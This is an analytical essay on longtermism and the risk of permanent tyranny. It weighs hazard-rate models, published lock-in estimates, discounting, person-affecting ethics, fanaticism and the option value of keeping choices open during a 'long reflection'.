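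MacAskill thinks rulers who had secured their rule for one period would probably try to secure it for the next, since power helps people protect whatever they value. This is plausible, but rulers have always had that motive and most still fell. For the hazard to keep falling, each period of security has to help them deal with the dangers of a period twice as long, including dangers nobody has thought of. Confucianism had official standing in China for some two thousand years, and that didn't prepare its defenders for industrial rivals.

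Rivals could also use the time to prepare. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary of his argument, asked whether immortal institutions with conflicting values would keep fighting, so that natural selection continued. If they did, a regime might spend each period just keeping up with its rivals. MacAskill's example avoids this problem by starting with a world government, so any estimate has to include the chance that one ever forms.

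### Would every society get locked in eventually?

Lock-in might also become likely simply because there is so much time for it to happen. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that if a society has a fixed chance of entering a stable state each year, we should expect it to enter one eventually. If that chance is 0.01% a year and the society can't leave the state once it enters, it has a 63% chance of being locked in after 10,000 years and more than a 99.99% chance after 100,000.

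This changes a lot if the stable states can end. The long-run share of time that a society spends in them is

entry rate / (entry rate + exit rate)

If a society has a 0.01% chance each year of entering a stable state and a 0.1% chance each year of leaving it, it will spend an average of 10,000 years outside that state and then 1,000 years inside it. In the long run, it will be in the stable state about 9% of the time. That share would be 50% if the annual chance of leaving were also 0.01%, and 99% if it were one in a million. English slavery followed a somewhat similar pattern of exit and re-entry, since it died out in England in the Middle Ages and English colonists later built new slave societies overseas.

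However, the argument needs only a few states with no exit. Suppose one stable state in a hundred is inescapable and the rest last 1,000 years on average. Society would move in and out of the temporary ones, but after an average of about 1.1 million years it would enter one it could never leave. The Earth should stay habitable for much longer than that, for hundreds of millions of years.

Even then, the permanent state needn't be a tyranny. Extinction is also permanent, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a society might permanently protect basic human rights. The argument is no reason to expect a permanent tyranny rather than a permanently free society. If the chance of entering a permanent tyranny is 0.01% a year and the chance of entering a permanently free society is 0.03%, tyranny comes first only a quarter of the time.

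The chance of entering a stable state might change over time. If the chance of a permanent tyranny is 1% this century and halves every century after that, the chance of one ever arising is only about 2%. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman anticipate this objection, saying that if all the stable states that seem possible now became permanently very unlikely, society would already have partly stabilised itself. This is fair, but a society that has made tyranny permanently unlikely hasn't suffered the kind of lock-in that people fear.

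### The published estimates

Several authors have put numbers on lock-in, but their numbers measure different things.

| Source | What the number refers to | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Caplan | A totalitarian world government emerges within 1,000 years and lasts at least 1,000 years | 5% |
| 80,000 Hours | Somebody entrenches a totalitarian regime, over roughly the next century | 0.3% |
| Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman | A society stable for a trillion years is possible, given AGI and no interference from aliens | At least 20% |
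| MacAskill | How much of the variance in the future's value will disappear this century | About a third |

Caplan's 5% estimate depends mostly on whether the world unites. In a passage that 80,000 Hours reproduces, he says it would fall to 0.1% if the number of independent countries didn't decrease over the next thousand years, and rise to 25% if the number fell to one. Combined with his overall 5%, this implies that he gives a single world state at most a 20% chance. He says cheap genetic screening for personality would lower his estimate to 3% if parents could use it as they liked, but raise it to 10% if governments regulated it extensively.

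Caplan acknowledges the "complexity and guesswork" behind the figure. On his blog, Caplan (2008) said that readers who feared for their own future because of the chapter were taking him too seriously. His estimate also covers only a thousand years. A regime with a constant yearly risk of ending that gave it even odds of lasting a thousand years would have practically no chance of lasting a million.

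80,000 Hours estimates the chance of entrenchment by multiplying three guesses: a 25% chance that future technology makes it possible, a 25% chance that somebody then tries it, and a 5% chance that they succeed. The product is about 0.3%. Doubling all three guesses would raise it to 2.5%, and halving them would lower it to 0.04%. The organisation says it is very uncertain about all three guesses, and that the last is low partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist.

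A steady risk of 0.3% per century would add up to about 3% over a thousand years, which looks close to Caplan's 5%. But Caplan counts only world governments, while 80,000 Hours also discusses a dictator who permanently controls one large country. The two estimates also may not be fully independent, because 80,000 Hours cites Caplan's figure in the same article. 80,000 Hours' later profile, *Extreme power concentration*, ranks that broader problem among the most pressing in the world, but this ranking depends on more than how likely the problem is.

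The 20% figure from Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman is the probability that a trillion-year society is technologically feasible, not the probability that lock-in will happen. They regard 20% as the least that their arguments support, and their best guess is that such a society is more likely than not to be possible. Estimating the chance of an actual permanent tyranny also requires multiplying by the chance that AGI arrives, that some group becomes dominant, that it wants a tyranny and that it succeeds.

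MacAskill's figure of one third is the amount by which he expects events this century to reduce the variance in the future's value, not the probability of lock-in. There might be a one-in-three chance that these events settle the future's value completely and a two-in-three chance that they settle nothing. Or they might be certain to narrow the range somewhat and leave most of it open. The future could turn out well in either case. He attributes most of the reduction to things other than human extinction or AI disempowering humanity, so those two together account for less than a sixth of the total variance.

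How to interpret MacAskill's figure also depends on whose uncertainty he means. If researchers discovered that AI alignment was easy, they would become less uncertain about the future even though nobody had locked anything in. The well-informed observer in Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's definition would already know this, so the discovery wouldn't change that observer's uncertainty. If the figure describes MacAskill's own uncertainty, some of the third may come from learning rather than from lock-in.

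MacAskill presents the figure as his own view. It depends on AGI arriving soon enough, and in 2025 he cited forecasts on the website Metaculus that gave a 77% chance of AGI by 2045 and 90% by 2100. In his summary for Forethought, he gives a more than 1 in 3 chance that an "intelligence explosion", a period of extremely rapid AI progress, will start within ten years, though he says he isn't very confident that the events he describes will happen. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky calls his own earlier case for lock-in "pretty hand-wavy".

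### How much evidence would be enough?

Suppose a world tyranny has just taken power. An observer thinks there is an 80% chance that the regime has a 1% risk of ending each year, and a 20% chance that this risk is practically zero. The regime's chance of lasting a million years is then about 20%, because it would almost certainly end sooner if the yearly risk were 1%. If the regime survives a century, the observer should raise that 20% to 41%. After 500 years it should be 97%, but by then some twenty generations would have lived under the regime.

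Even the 97% depends on there being only two possible hazards. A regime with a hazard of 0.01% a year has a 95% chance of lasting 500 years, so survival for that long hardly distinguishes it from a permanent one. Yet a regime with that hazard has practically no chance of lasting a million years.

Estimating a regime's chance of collapse when no regime of its kind has collapsed is like the problem engineers face when they estimate the failure rate of a machine that has never failed. To be 95% confident that the chance was below one in a million a year, an observer would need about three million years of rule without a collapse, such as 200 governments of the same kind lasting 15,000 years each. Nobody has yet seen one government of the kind that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe.

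## Whether longer-lasting harm deserves greater weight

Nobody can yet show that a tyranny would be permanent, but longtermists don't need certainty. They weigh a harm by how bad it is, how long it lasts and how likely it is, so a small chance of a very long tyranny can count for more than a certain harm that fades over a few centuries. Their argument has five premises:

1. Humanity's future may be vast.
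2. A harm matters just as much whenever it happens.
3. Some states of the world, once they begin, last for much of that future.
4. People today can predictably change how likely those states are.
5. People should rank actions by expected value.

In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) make a deliberately cautious estimate of the number of future people. If humanity has only a 0.1% chance of surviving for another billion years, with ten billion people living in each century, the expected number is 100 trillion, more than 10,000 times the number alive today.

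They compare the world to a windy putting green. The wind rolls a golf ball back and forth, but if the ball drops into a hole, it stays there. Extinction is one such hole, and a permanent tyranny would be another.

In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) show that people can reduce the risk of extinction by citing an estimate that a $20 billion asteroid-deflection system could halve a one-in-a-million risk of an extinction-level impact this century. Multiplying 100 trillion future people by that reduction, one in two million, gives 50 million expected lives saved at $400 each. Saving a life with antimalarial bednets, which they treat as roughly the best that money can do in the near future, costs about $4,000 by their estimate. They conclude that our actions matter most for their effects on the far future, meaning everything after about a century from now. They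 call this view strong longtermism.

### Harm as the area under a curve

Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, draws humanity's history as a curve whose height at any moment is how well things are going. The area under the curve is the total value of the future. If the average height is *v* and humanity lasts for a time *T*, the total is

*V* = *v* × *T*

An event that permanently lowers the curve by a fixed amount *d* reduces *V* by *d* × *T*, so the loss grows in proportion to how long humanity lasts. An event that makes every later moment 10% less valuable reduces *V* by 10%. A permanent tyranny could have either effect. The damage from most events fades, and Ord allows for this by multiplying the drop by a factor that starts at 1 and declines over time.

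In an example with invented units, a fading harm starts at 100 units a year and halves every 200 years, like a brutal institution whose after-effects slowly disappear. A lasting harm stays at 1 unit a year for a million years. The fading harm is worse in each of the first 1,300 years, but the lasting harm is about 35 times as large in total. The table shows how the comparison changes under different assumptions.

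| Assumption | Fading harm | Lasting harm |
|---|---|---|
| Both happen, and every year counts equally | 28,900 | 1,000,000 |
| The lasting harm has only a 3% chance of happening | 28,900 | 30,000 |
| Harm counts for 1% less with each year of delay | 7,400 | 100 |
| Outside events have a 0.01% chance each year of cancelling either harm | 28,000 | 10,000 |
| Humanity has a 20% chance of extinction each century | 17,600 | 450 |

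Ord's method works only for values that people can add up and assign to a date. It can include art, ecosystems and inequality between people alive at the same time, but not inequality between generations. Ord also says the method leaves out any part of morality that doesn't concern value, such as personal freedoms or rules that nobody may break. His curve can therefore help show how bad a tyranny would be, but not what anyone may do to prevent it.

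### Discounting later harm

Economists usually give less weight to costs and benefits that arrive later. Ord accepts this for money, because people can invest it in the meantime and later generations will probably be richer. Neither reason applies to suffering; economic growth, for example, won't make torture in 2200 less painful.

Some economists also discount later harm simply because it is later. Greaves and colleagues test this idea with a choice between saving one person from torture ten years from now and saving two people a hundred years from now. They think one should clearly save the two. But at a discount rate of 1% a year, the two later victims together count for only 0.8 times as much as the earlier one, so a discounter would save the one. Someone in 1500 who discounted at the same rate would have given the suffering of a slave in 1850 about a thirty-third of the weight of the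 same suffering in their own time, which seems hard to justify.

Any discount rate above about 0.0035% a year reverses the ranking in the table, so that the fading harm counts for more than the lasting one. Such a small rate is enough because discounting compounds. More ordinary kinds of partiality don't have the same effect. If people owe more to those alive now, and so count all harm in the next hundred years ten times over, the fading harm rises to about 105,000 units, but the lasting harm is still more than nine times as large.

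Another reason to discount later harm is that humanity might not survive to experience it. Ord agrees that this matters but treats it as uncertainty about how long the curve continues. His approach seems better than a fixed discount rate, because the risk of extinction can change and people can affect it.

### People who might never exist

Many people don't think it is bad for anyone if a happy person never comes into existence. According to person-affecting views in ethics, people should care about making lives good but not about creating good lives. On such a view, the fact that billions of people would never be born adds little to the badness of extinction.

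Greaves and colleagues accept that, on these views, extinction might not be so bad and might even be good. They argue that people with these views should still care about the far future, because states other than extinction can also last. This reply is especially strong for tyranny, because its victims would exist and suffer. Some philosophers also give more weight to bad lives than to good ones, which would make a lasting tyranny even worse.

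A world takeover would affect who met whom and when they had children, so after a few generations almost everyone born would be someone who would not otherwise have existed. The philosopher David Thorstad notes in *The scope of longtermism* that some views give less weight to long-term benefits for such people. On the strictest person-affecting views, the takeover did no harm to a woman born under the tyranny three hundred years later, provided her life is worth living, because she would not have existed without it. On these views, the rulers of her own time could still harm her.

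But the same reasoning implies that the slave traders of 1700 did not harm people born into slavery in 1800 whose grandparents had met on a plantation, which few people would accept. It is more plausible to compare the well-being of people under the tyranny with that of the people who would have lived instead, and by that comparison the takeover is terrible.

### Whether anyone can make a lasting difference

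Even if lasting harm matters more, people may not be able to predict what would prevent it. Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, points out that the effects of most actions become harder to predict further into the future. In Philip Tetlock's research on political forecasting, experts' accuracy fell towards chance at about five years but remained somewhat better than chance. It is also hard to find anyone in history who predicted the effects of their actions even centuries later.

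Some effects are easy to make last. Tarsney says that if he buried a corrosion-resistant object deep underground, he could be reasonably confident that it would still be there in a million years and that nobody else would have put it there. But the object wouldn't matter to anyone. He thinks an agent who knew the real odds of every outcome could almost certainly find a way to have important and lasting effects, so he attributes the difficulty of doing this to our ignorance rather than a lack of power.

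Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would add about 10,000 years of healthy life. Research on pandemics might instead slightly reduce the risk that civilisation ends. He counts the far-future benefit of the research starting a thousand years from now, and allows for later events that would cancel it. Another catastrophe might destroy the civilisation the research had saved, or a new civilisation might have arisen even if this one had died out. The chance of such events reduces the weight of later benefits, as a discount rate would.

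His model can also apply to political institutions. Suppose campaigners prevent a tyranny that would have had a 0.01% chance of falling each year. Suppose also that the free world they preserve has a 0.03% chance each year of falling under another tyranny that is just as bad. Either event would erase the difference they made, so on average it lasts

1 / (0.0001 + 0.0003) = 2,500 years

although the tyranny would have lasted 10,000 years on average. To do lasting good, campaigners need freedom to be durable as well as tyranny.

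The results depend heavily on how large civilisation becomes. If humanity stays on Earth and stops growing, the stakes are roughly proportional to how long an effect lasts. If humanity spreads through space, Tarsney expects the value at stake eventually to grow with the cube of time. In a simplified version of that model, making events that would cancel the effect ten times rarer increases the expected stakes 10,000-fold. Even if someone gives this lower rate of cancelling events only a 1% chance, it accounts for about 99% of the total expected stakes.

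Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism looks robust to these doubts if people simply maximise expected value, but that on some plausible assumptions it depends heavily on tiny chances of enormous benefits.

### How many decisions does this affect?

Thorstad accepts that the far future might dominate a few decisions but doubts that it dominates most. His strongest example in favour of longtermism is the Space Guard Survey, which the US Congress funded in the 1990s to look for dangerous asteroids. It has found roughly 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, at a cost of about $70 million.

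He estimates that the survey cost about $7 per expected future life saved, assuming only ten trillion future people. His stated inputs seem to give a much higher figure. If large asteroids strike once in 6,000 centuries, and an undetected strike has a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, then preventing that risk for a century saves about 1,700 expected lives, at $42,000 each. The $7 figure leaves out how rare the strikes are. At $42,000 a life, the survey would have been worse value than bednets, though larger estimates of the future population would make it far better value.

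Thorstad argues that for most other decisions, as possible long-term effects get larger, their probability falls faster than their importance grows. For example, if an action's long-term effects follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation equal to the value of ten lives, the chance that it does more good than saving fifty lives is less than one in a million. He doesn't claim that a bell curve is always the right model. As evidence, he cites economists' studies of persistence, where few of the leading results survived Conley and Kelly's corrections.

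A bell curve would be a poor model of the possible long-term effects of a decision that might cause or prevent a lock-in, because most of those effects would be close to zero and a few would be enormous. Thorstad is probably right that hardly any ordinary decisions are like this, but his argument doesn't justify ignoring the few decisions that might be, such as whether to let one government control every army in the world.

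### If humanity is unlikely to last

Longtermists often argue that humanity faces a high risk of extinction, and that reducing it is therefore enormously valuable. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad shows that high risk can have the opposite effect. Suppose every century has the same value, and humanity has a 20% chance of dying out in each one. Removing this century's risk gives humanity an extra 20% chance of survival. But survivors could expect only five centuries of value, including this one, so the gain is worth

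20% × 5 = 1 century

If the risk is 0.1% per century, survivors could expect 1,000 centuries, but eliminating this century's risk removes only a 0.1% chance of losing them, so the gain is worth one century. In this model, reducing this century's risk can't be worth more than one century like our own.

Even a lasting tyranny would end if humanity went extinct. The last row of the table assumes a 20% chance of extinction in every century. The lasting harm then falls from a million units to about 450, while the fading harm falls by less than half because most of it happens early. Anyone who thinks humanity will probably die out soon therefore has good reason to worry less about permanent oppression and more about oppression now.

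Longtermists can reply that the present is unusually dangerous and that the risk will soon fall. Thorstad agrees that this could make the stakes enormous again, but only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century after that, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 16 centuries. The same cut is worth 2.8 centuries if the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, and a tenth of a century if it lasts fifty.

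Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far. Carl Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad complains that they give few details about how. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as societies get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they will spend more on safety. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments. He mainly replies that new technology, not consumption, causes most of the danger, and that each country would rather let others pay for safety.

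A single world authority might reduce the risk by controlling dangerous technology everywhere. Thorstad mentions the suggestion that AI could make such an authority possible but doesn't assess it. This solution is alarming for anyone who fears permanent tyranny, because an authority that could keep humanity safe for a million years might also be able to oppress it for that long.

### Small chances of enormous harms

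The longer a harm could last, the less likely it needs to be to outweigh everything else. If the lasting harm in the table went on for a trillion years, a chance of 1 in 35 million would make it as serious as the fading harm. Greaves and MacAskill write that the largest future one takes at all seriously tends to dominate the calculation. For example, a 0.01% chance that humanity fills the Milky Way adds at least 10<sup>32</sup> expected people, so one's views about smaller futures hardly matter.

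Philosophers call it "fanaticism" to let a tiny chance of a vast benefit outweigh a near-certain smaller one. It seems absurd to leave a prisoner in a labour camp because the money that could free them would, if spent elsewhere, have a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing something worse a million years from now.

Ignoring very small probabilities, the obvious solution, causes problems of its own. If a factory exposes a billion people to a one-in-ten-million risk of death, about a hundred of them will die, although the risk to each is negligible. There is also no obvious place to draw the line. A series of options might start with a certainty of saving ten lives, followed by a 99% chance of saving a hundred, a 98% chance of saving a thousand, and so on. Each step looks like an improvement, because it multiplies the lives saved by ten and lowers the chance by only about 1% of its value. But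 after a thousand steps the chance is 1 in 23,000, and further steps can make it as small as one likes. Anyone who rejects the end of the series has to reject a particular step, and so give up a chance to save ten times as many lives because of a very slight difference in probability.

Weighing permanent tyranny may not require such extreme reasoning. The 3% chance that makes the two harms equal isn't tiny, and neither is 80,000 Hours' estimate of about 0.3% for an entrenched totalitarian regime. But a particular campaign has a much smaller chance of preventing such a regime. If it could reduce that 0.3% by one part in ten thousand, it would have about a 1 in 3 million chance of making the difference.

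In *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*, Haydn Belfield says that longtermists don't need to rely on tiny probabilities. He cites Ord's estimate of a one-in-six existential risk this century and thinks good policies, such as strong arms control, could reduce the risk by 1–10%. But Thorstad's model implies that if the risk stays that high, the future is too short for the stakes to be astronomical. Belfield's argument therefore depends on the risk being high now and very low later, and Thorstad doubts that it will fall that low.

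### The claims of people who are oppressed now

Even if preventing a future tyranny would do the most good, people might still owe more to those who are oppressed today. Greaves and colleagues argue that longtermist action is a duty as well as a good idea. They conclude that people must do whatever has the best effects when those effects are much better than the alternatives and the extra personal sacrifice is small. For example, a passer-by must wade into a pond and ruin their clothes to save a drowning child, but not to fetch the child's football.

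Under this principle, a loss to the person acting is a separate consideration, but a loss to people who then go without help is not. The pond example doesn't raise this problem because nobody else is drowning. If a donor moves money from freeing forced labourers to preventing future tyrannies, the donor loses nothing, while the labourers may lose years of their lives. Their loss counts only as one effect among others, and the expected number of future people can easily outweigh it.

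Some duties also don't depend on doing the most good. A man who owes his neighbour £1,000 can't refuse to pay because a charity would make better use of the money. If Harrison is right that a claim to reparation can survive changed circumstances, a government that owes reparation to a people can't cancel the debt because far more people may live in the future. Longtermists can accept this and still argue about how to spend resources that aren't owed to anyone. Their view would then be narrower, but more believable, than the claim that far-future effects matter most.

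### Could longtermism excuse atrocities?

The philosopher Émile Torres fears that people could use longtermism to justify terrible acts. Torres was responding partly to Bostrom, who calculated in 2013 that, given even a 1% chance of an enormous future civilisation of simulated minds, reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point would be worth far more than a billion human lives. Torres imagines someone choosing between two buttons, one that saves a billion people from electrocution and one that reduces existential risk by an almost negligible amount. By Bostrom's calculation, they should press the second. Belfield's *Response* describes the charge as being that a longtermist would even have to be willing to destroy Germany with nuclear weapons to prevent extinction.

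Belfield agrees with many of Torres's criticisms of Bostrom but thinks newer versions of longtermism avoid them. He says people can care about the far future without being utilitarians, for example because they feel obliged to continue what earlier generations began. He also points out that philosophers have long objected to utilitarianism in general on the grounds that it could justify sacrificing innocent people. He adds that longtermists put a high priority on peace and disarmament.

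These replies show that longtermists don't have to approve of atrocities, but others could still misuse the idea. Stalin's government justified brutality by promising a better future, and a ruler could cite longtermism in the same way even if longtermist philosophers objected. The possible stakes are also far higher than those of most causes, so longtermism could appear to justify more harm.

Mass surveillance is a more realistic case than bombing Germany. Bostrom has explored whether extremely intrusive surveillance might be necessary if technology ever let small groups cause mass destruction. Belfield objects that Bostrom has misjudged the threat. He argues that the main dangers so far have come from armed forces and large companies, so watching everybody would bring little benefit. This is a good reason to oppose surveillance now, but it depends on where the danger comes from. Suppose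 a surveillance state would lower the risk of extinction from 20% to 10% but create a 5% chance of permanent tyranny. If both outcomes are equally bad, the total risk falls from 20% to 15%, so someone who considered only expected value would have to support the surveillance state.

Rights could prevent this. A longtermist can hold that nobody may kill, torture or enslave people for the sake of the future, and use expected value only to choose among the options that remain. Greaves and MacAskill come close to such a limit when they compare only the far-future benefits that people can achieve "without net near-future harm". But a policy that killed a thousand people and saved two thousand would still pass, because it would cause no net harm.

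The limits also have to be very strong. Many people think it is wrong to kill one innocent person to save two, but perhaps not to save a million. If the expected number of future people is 100 trillion, lowering the risk of extinction by 1 in 100 million saves a million expected lives. Anyone who accepts killing an innocent person to save a million lives would then have to accept it for a reduction in risk too small to ever detect.

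One solution is to make the most important rights absolute. Another is to allow violations only when a disaster is close and almost certain, and when violating the rights would almost certainly prevent it. The second option would still allow terrible acts in an extreme emergency, but it would rule out nearly every sacrifice for the distant future, because nobody can predict it with that much certainty.

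### Who decides which futures count

Torres also accuses longtermists of supporting a form of white supremacy by giving money to people in rich countries instead of to the very poor. Belfield answers that future generations are the intended beneficiaries, and that discounting people because of when they are born resembles discounting them because of their race. Like Ord, he adds that future people can't defend themselves. His reply is fair about who is meant to benefit, but it doesn't address who makes the decisions.

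In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that a small and unrepresentative group has decided what counts as an existential catastrophe. They say the field has relied mainly on total utilitarianism, strong longtermism and transhumanism (the view that it is worth exploring ways for people to become more than human). In one survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. Most researchers on existential risk work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and very rich donors provide much of the funding.

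These values affect which futures count as ruined. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes any failure to reach technological maturity. Cremer and Kemp point out that this puts a billion years of people living sustainably and as equals, without major new technology, in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war.

Belfield thinks Ord's definition avoids this problem. Ord wants humanity to make itself safe first and then take a long time to decide what to do with its potential, and people might decide never to leave the Earth. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can protect humanity's potential without first having some idea of which futures are good. Someone who hopes to overcome the limits of human biology sees slower technological progress as a threat, while other people can see faster progress as one.

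Cremer and Kemp's objection is weaker for permanent tyranny than for technological stagnation, because people with very different values dread tyranny. They themselves suggest starting with the dystopias that most ethical theories would reject.

Cremer and Kemp also doubt that anyone understands societies well enough to distinguish existential catastrophes from other global ones. They say that whether a single global catastrophe could fundamentally change humanity's course is one of history's great unanswered questions. If they are right, there is another reason to doubt that humanity could recover from every past genocide.

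They want the wider public to help decide which risks are worth taking, through deliberation as well as surveys. This would not guarantee good decisions. An assembly of British voters in 1700 would probably have supported slavery, and future people can't attend any assembly. But that assembly would also have excluded the people enslaved in the colonies, who could have told it a great deal about what "recoverable" harm was like.

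## Keeping choices open, and the case for making some rules permanent

If British voters had endorsed slavery in 1700, later voters could still have reversed the decision. But if the voters of 1700 had made it permanent, nobody could have corrected it, however many people came to see that it was wrong. This is a second reason to fear permanence, besides the extra years of harm it adds. It requires only that people today are wrong about some important things and that later generations might find out which, so it doesn't depend on trillions of future people or on tiny probabilities.

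### What the chance to learn is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and Claude Henry in a separate paper, studied irreversible decisions to develop land, such as clearing an ancient forest. The usual method compared the average benefits of developing the land with those of preserving it. The three economists showed that this undervalues preservation if people will learn more before they have to choose again, because it leaves out the value of keeping the choice open.

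Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the proof. Let *B*<sub>0</sub> be the later benefit of leaving the land wild and *B*<sub>1</sub> the later benefit of developing it, both uncertain today. Then

E[max(*B*<sub>0</sub>, *B*<sub>1</sub>)] ≥ max(E[*B*<sub>0</sub>], E[*B*<sub>1</sub>])

where E means the average over everything that might turn out to be true. The left side is what people can expect if they learn the benefits and then pick the larger one. The right side is what they can expect if they have to pick by the averages. The left side is never smaller, because people who have learned the truth can still do whatever looked best beforehand. Economists call the difference "quasi-option value", and it exists even for people who don't mind taking risks. Fisher concedes that ignoring it may seem irrational, but says that generations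 of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, have done so.

The same reasoning applies to a constitution. Suppose a government can make a rule permanent, for an immediate gain of 1. There is a 60% chance that the rule is right, which brings a further gain of 10 later, and a 40% chance that it is wrong, which brings a loss of 10 later. Never adopting the rule is worth 0.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
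|---|---|---|
| Fix the rule permanently now | 1 + 6 − 4 | 3 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then fix it anyway | 6 − 4 | 2 |
| Wait, learn the truth, then fix it only if it is right | 6 | 6 |
| Adopt it now, learn the truth, then drop it if it is wrong | 1 + 6 | 7 |

A government that compared making the rule permanent only with doing nothing would go ahead, since 3 is more than 0. But if it will learn the truth later, it should wait, because waiting is worth 6. Permanence creates the whole difficulty, since a government that could drop the rule later would have no reason to wait (last row).

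Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, divides the value of waiting, here 6, into two parts. Being able to adopt the rule later is worth 2 even if nobody learns anything, and learning adds the other 4. A government should act now only if acting is worth more than both parts together. If the immediate gain were 3 instead of 1, fixing the rule now would be worth 5, which is more than the 4 from learning but still less than the 6 from waiting.

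In practice the value of learning can be large or small. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which the value of learning mattered much less than ordinary questions, such as how to value a forest's benefits to the rest of the world. But in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the cost of committing now instead of learning for another year was more than 75% of the average amount people would pay. Nobody has a comparable estimate for a society's basic rules.

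### When waiting is the wrong choice

Waiting wins in the example only under certain assumptions. The table changes one at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Assumption | Fixing the rule now is better if |
|---|---|
| Immediate gain from the rule (1) | it is above 4 |
| Chance that the rule is right (60%) | it is above 90% |
| Chance that later inquiry gives the right answer (100%) | it is below 70% |
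| Chance that somebody else imposes a rule worth −10 while the government waits (0%) | it is above about 19% |

The last figure comes from setting the value of waiting, 6 × (1 − *p*) − 10*p*, equal to 3, which gives *p* = 3/16. A government that fears a takeover may therefore be right to make a rule permanent even if it isn't sure about the rule.

The immediate gain matters most when people are already suffering. In the model, a single decision-maker both chooses to wait and bears the harm of waiting, so it can make a delay like Pennsylvania's gradual abolition look much less harmful than it was for the people who stayed enslaved.

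Cass Sunstein has used option value to support an "irreversible harm precautionary principle". When regulators can't tell how likely an irreversible harm is, he thinks they should pay extra to keep the ability to avoid it until they know more. The principle is sensible, but it gives no clear answer when the precaution is irreversible too. The OECD notes that climate policy has this problem, since money spent on action can't be recovered and the warming caused by delay can't be reversed. The world authority from the previous section would raise the same problem if nobody could dissolve it.

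Expecting to learn more doesn't always favour caution. In Arrow and Fisher's model, people either develop the land or leave it alone. The economist Larry Epstein showed in 1980 that when people can choose how far to commit themselves, the prospect of better information can justify a larger commitment now. Suppose a town has ten barrels of irreplaceable fuel and knows a flood will hit either its north side or its south side. Protecting one side takes three barrels. If the town won't learn in time which side is in danger, it has to save six barrels and can burn four now. If it expects a warning, it needs to save only three and can burn seven, so the prospect of better information leads it to use up more of what it can't replace.

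The value of keeping an option open also depends on what later people do with it. In the example, it makes no difference whether they choose badly because their inquiry misled them or because they have bad aims. MacAskill is fairly pessimistic about later people. He thinks humanity probably has a better than 80% chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, but that even if it does, the expected value of the future is less than a tenth of that of the best feasible futures. He and Fin Moorhouse argue that a near-best future is a narrow target that later generations are unlikely to hit. Their freedom still has value, since they might do better than a rule that someone fixed in ignorance. But anyone who wants to keep choices open for them also has reason to care what kind of people they will be.

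### The long reflection

Ord and MacAskill have proposed keeping choices open for humanity as a whole. In *The Precipice*, Ord imagines humanity's future in three phases. People first reduce existential risk to a low level and keep it there. They then take their time working out how best to use humanity's potential, in what he calls the Long Reflection. They try to achieve that potential only after the reflection. Ord wants people to be confident about the broad shape of their aims before they take any bold step they might be unable to reverse, such as redesigning human biology.

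Robin Hanson's Overcoming Bias post *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* collects proposals for the length of the long reflection, which range from centuries to a million years. MacAskill has talked of 10 billion people debating what is valuable for 10,000 years. If humanity lasts a billion years, that is 0.001% of its future, so he thinks little would be lost by the delay. He wants so much thought because people have been confident in moral views that turned out to be wrong. In an interview quoted in Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, he says that Aristotle was brilliant and morally serious but still justified slavery, because he thought some people could have good lives only if others were slaves. Someone like Aristotle might have been more than 90% sure of a rule permitting slavery, so confidence alone is a poor reason to make a rule permanent.

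The delay itself does little harm, but the risks of a long pause add up. If there is a 0.01% chance each year that somebody breaks the pause and imposes a terrible rule on everyone, the total risk passes the 19% in the example after about 2,100 years. Stocker thinks people would have strong motives to break it. Whoever settled space first might gain so much that waiting would be irrational, and once everyone knew this, nobody would expect the pause to last. Stocker concludes that only authoritarian institutions could enforce it, so people would have to make some of the most important political choices before the reflection began. They would also have to make such choices beforehand if ending the risk of nuclear war required a world government, or if they wanted to enhance people's intelligence to improve the reflection.

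Hanson objects that small choices, as well as dramatic decisions, can cause irreversible change. Within a few decades, many choices in work, family life and technology add up to changes that people could undo only with enormous difficulty. To prevent such changes for centuries, an authority would have to control people's lives far more closely than it would to prevent nuclear war. People would also get used to a static world and might come to think it ideal. If ending the pause required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

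In the passages Hanson quotes, Ord says that a world government could lead to global totalitarianism or permanently fix bad values. He would prefer the fewest binding rules that could stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. That is a reasonable answer if the reflection forbids only a few drastic acts. But it would then allow ordinary change, so values would keep drifting while people debated them. This version is much more feasible than the one Hanson attacks, but it keeps fewer choices open.

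Even a stable pause might not produce better moral views. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that war, trade and practical problems force people to reason well, and that without these pressures, ideas that are merely fun to believe or useful for shaming rivals would do better. Its example is Japan, which largely shut out the world for two centuries and, as far as the author knows, made no great advances. The author reads the proposal as hostile to economic growth but admits that Ord and MacAskill may not intend this.

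The history of abolition gives the argument some support. Brown thinks the American Revolution spurred the British campaign, and neither that war nor the revolt in Saint-Domingue was much like a calm debate. But war and commercial rivalry had also built the slave trade, so they don't reliably lead people to moral truth. A long debate that included everyone would at least differ from Aristotle's Athens, where slaves had no say.

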